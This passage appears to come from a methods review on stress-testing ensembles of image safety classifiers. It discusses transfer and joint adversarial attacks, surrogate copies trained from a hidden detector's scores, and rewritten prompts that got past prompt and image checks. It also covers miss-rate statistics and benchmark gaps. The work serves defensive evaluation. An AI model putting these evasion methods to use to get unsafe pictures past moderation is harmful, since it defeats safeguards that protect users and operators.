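For each encoder family in the ensemble, testers should run the transfer attack once with surrogates from that family and once without them. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) found in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* that attacks on vision-language models work mainly through the image encoder, which is a good reason to group the detectors by encoder family. If the ensemble misses few pictures when the attack uses no CLIP surrogates but many when it does, its protection depends on attackers not guessing that it uses CLIP.

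Leaving out a family doesn't guarantee a low miss rate. In *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (2026), an attacker collected 9,000 scores from a hidden detector of AI-generated pictures and used them to train a copy on top of CLIP. Attacks computed on the copy made the hidden detector accept 45 of 117 generated pictures (38%) as real, even though that detector did not use CLIP. None of the 122 real pictures attacked passed as generated. A combined success rate of 19% would have hidden this difference, so a test of an output checker should report separately how often unsafe pictures pass as safe.

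### Is the altered picture still unsafe?

An attack can get an unsafe picture past the ensemble by damaging it so badly that it is no longer unsafe. Human reviewers should therefore look at every altered picture that passes and decide whether it is still unsafe. If an attack on 500 unsafe pictures gets 100 past the ensemble, and reviewers find that 40 of those are still unsafe, the miss rate is 8%, not 20%.

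The share of prompts that get past the checks can be much larger than the share that produce a harmful picture. *JailbreakDiffBench* (Jin, Weng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for the checks around image generators, tested attacks that rewrite forbidden prompts. With one generator, 57% of the prompts rewritten by one method got past both the prompt check and the image check, but a majority of five annotators confirmed a harmful picture for only 8%.

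That 8% may be slightly too low. According to the supplement to *JailbreakDiffBench*, a picture counts only if GPT-4o also classifies it as harmful, and GPT-4o caught only 86% of unsafe pictures in another part of the benchmark.

*Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial moderation services with simple changes to pictures, and limited the damage to the pictures with a formula that compares the structure of the original and the altered version. This similarity score is a weaker safeguard than human review, because a high score doesn't establish that a person would still call the picture pornographic.

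Human labels contain errors too, so testers should report how well the annotators agree. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* reports agreement of 0.79 between two annotators of generated pictures, while UnsafeBench reports 0.47 among three annotators on the same scale. With agreement as low as UnsafeBench's, a few doubtful labels could outnumber a good ensemble's real misses.

### Why testers should attack every member at once

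Testing a commercial checker with a joint attack requires access that outsiders usually lack. The operator can give authorised testers that access in a closed environment, then publish the miss rates without releasing the attacked pictures or the code.

A transfer test alone can give false confidence, as the linear example with four detectors showed. Attacking all the detectors jointly also shows the operator what would happen if a private detector leaked or an attacker correctly guessed which public detectors the ensemble uses.

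The testers need to know about every step between the finished picture and the verdict, including any resizing or random cropping. Malik and colleagues (2026) found that randomly changing the picture before it reached the model raised performance under attack from near zero to about the level of adversarially trained models. But their attacker didn't know about those changes, so the result doesn't apply to an attacker who does.

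Using both transfer and joint attacks helps distinguish between the competing claims. If an ensemble beats both its best member and the stronger single model under a joint attack, the result supports the case for diversity. If it beats them only under transfer attacks, its advantage lasts only while attackers lack good copies of its members. If it beats them under neither, it is a poor use of computing time as a defence against attack, though it may still be useful for other purposes.

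### Signs of a weak attack

An ensemble may have a low miss rate under attack only because the testers searched badly for changes that fool it. Every change allowed at a small budget, the limit on how much each pixel may change, is also allowed at a larger one, so the attack's success rate should not fall as the budget grows. Hooda and colleagues' frequency ensembles appeared more robust at 8/255 than at 1/255, so the attack at the larger budget must have missed changes that would have worked.

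With no similarity limit, an attack on the picture should succeed almost every time, since it could replace the unsafe picture with a harmless one. Reviewers would reject such a picture, so this check has to come before the human review. When Alecci and colleagues kept increasing one kind of random noise without a similarity limit, every picture the service had originally flagged eventually passed.

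Testers can check whether gradients help an attack by comparing the image change computed from them with random noise of the same size. If the two fool the ensemble about equally often, or a search that doesn't use gradients does better, the gradients are not helping the attack. Testers should also add attack steps and random starting points until the success rate stops rising.

A test can show whether an attack transfers only if the attack works on its own surrogate. Wang and colleagues required attacks to produce a particular wrong label at 4/255. Their plain attack succeeded on 99.4% of pictures against its surrogate and on none against the other architectures, which is good evidence of poor transfer. One specialised attack also failed on every picture against the other architectures, but it failed on every picture against its surrogate too.

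Another warning sign is an attack that fools other models more often than the one used to build it. Wang and colleagues' strongest specialised attack, built on an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B, fooled that model 4.4% of the time and two other adversarially trained classifiers 8.8% and 9.6% of the time. The other two were easier to fool, but the plain attack fooled the same ConvNeXt-B 14.2% of the time, so the specialised attack had missed many changes that worked.

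The joint attack can also help check whether the attacks on individual members were strong enough. A picture that passes an any-flag ensemble has fooled every member, so at the same budget and thresholds, a joint attack can't succeed more often than the best possible attack on any one member. If the joint attack has a higher measured success rate than the attack on one member, the attack on that member was too weak.

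### How many pictures are enough?

Suppose the ensemble blocks all 500 attacked pictures in a test. If its true miss rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.6%

so a true miss rate of about 0.6% is still possible at 95% confidence. To support a claim of 0.1%, the number of pictures without a single miss must be

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

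or about 3,000. If one picture gets through, the testers need about 4,700.

A small test can refute the 0.1% joint miss rate calculated earlier for three independent detectors much more easily than it can confirm it. If a shared weakness raised the rate to 5%, as in the earlier example, 500 pictures would produce about 25 misses.

Measuring the miss rate in each category takes far more pictures. A set of 500 pictures spread evenly over 11 categories has only about 45 in each, and finding no misses in 45 is still consistent with a miss rate of up to about 6.4%. Showing that the rate is at most 0.1% in every category would take about 33,000 pictures.

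These calculations also assume that the pictures are independent, but ten pictures from one prompt provide less information than ten from unrelated prompts. In *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, each set of 300 observations came from about 285 distinct pictures, and one measure of the attack's effect had a correlation of up to 0.21 among pictures of the same class. If an operator made 500 pictures from 50 prompts, and misses within a prompt had that correlation, the test would be worth roughly

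500 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 173

independent pictures. With no misses, it would still allow a true rate of about 1.7%.

Comparisons between systems can be just as uncertain. Suppose the best member misses five of 500 pictures and the ensemble misses none. If the two systems were equally good, all five differences would still favour the same system by chance one time in 16. These calculations also apply only to the attack that the testers ran, so even if a weak attack fails 3,000 times, that is poor evidence that a stronger one would fail.

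### What existing benchmarks leave out

Jin and colleagues used ten generators to make pictures for the part of JailbreakDiffBench that tests image checkers. People labelled 6,000 of the pictures as safe and 5,439 as unsafe. Nobody had altered the pictures to evade a detector. The table shows the results for six checkers.

| Checker | Unsafe pictures caught | Safe pictures wrongly blocked | Time per picture |
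|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 41.0% | 6.4% | 0.14 seconds |
| MultiHeaded | 53.5% | 4.2% | 0.20 seconds |
| LlavaGuard | 44.9% | 4.1% | 12.6 seconds |
| Azure's image moderation | 21.4% | 0.1% | not reported |
| OpenAI's omni-moderation | 4.0% | 0.3% | not reported |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 2.9% | not reported |

The detectors' false-alarm rates differ too much for a simple ranking. MultiHeaded caught two and a half times as many unsafe pictures as Azure's service, but wrongly blocked about 35 times as many safe ones. MultiHeaded and LlavaGuard had almost the same false-alarm rate, but MultiHeaded, the smaller model, caught more unsafe pictures in about a sixtieth of the time. The strongest single detector, which an ensemble has to beat, is therefore not necessarily the largest.

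Jin and colleagues ran the checkers on the same pictures but don't report how often two checkers missed the same unsafe picture. Based on the separate results, Q16 and MultiHeaded together could miss anywhere from 5.5% to 46.5% of the unsafe pictures. The benchmark's tests of rewritten prompts used only one image checker, MultiHeaded, so they don't measure shared misses either.

JailbreakDiffBench also doesn't break down its results for image checkers by category, which can make a detector look uniformly bad. OpenAI's omni-moderation caught 4.0% of the benchmark's unsafe pictures, but it flagged 91.2% of the pornographic pictures in Alecci and colleagues' sample. The different mix of content probably explains much of the gap, because omni-moderation checks images only for sexual content, violence and self-harm, while the prompts behind JailbreakDiffBench's pictures also cover subjects such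 as disinformation.

*FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer detectors on pictures that are dangerous because of how people could use them, such as forged records and diagrams of harmful procedures. The test used 500 pictures that people had confirmed as harmful and 200 harmless ones of similar kinds. Given only the picture, five dedicated detectors caught 1.6%, 5.6%, 14.6%, 20.4% and 44.0% of the harmful ones. Even if no two of them caught the same picture, the five together would still miss 13.8%.

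When Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 check separate conditions for each kind of harmful use, it caught 90.8% of the harmful pictures. No ensemble of those five detectors could have matched this at the same thresholds by flagging every picture that any member flagged. The comparison favours GPT-5.4, because the researchers based the conditions on the same five harmful uses that define the benchmark and did not equalise computing time. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms, but the test included only 200 harmless pictures, so its true false-alarm rate could still be 1.5%. Nobody altered the pictures to evade detection.

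Alecci and colleagues altered pornographic pictures and sent the same sample to services from OpenAI, Google and Amazon. At one similarity limit, a simple change caused the services to miss 30%, 32% and 46% of the pictures each had originally flagged. The researchers report each service separately, so the share that would have passed all three could be anywhere from zero to roughly 30%. They also didn't optimise the changes against any of the services, so this tests ordinary robustness, not resistance to a joint attack.

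Other benchmarks from 2026 address different weaknesses. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* and *PolicyShiftGuard* test whether guards can follow a changed policy, and *Making MLLMs Blind* covers harmful content hidden in harmless-looking pictures. None of them reports a joint attack on several image detectors.

JailbreakDiffBench's supplement argues that adversarial examples and direct attacks on models are nearly impossible in practice. That is a fair reason to focus on prompts when users can only type requests, but it is less convincing for services that accept uploaded pictures. A benchmark that leaves out these attacks also can't measure whether adding a detector makes the checker harder to fool.
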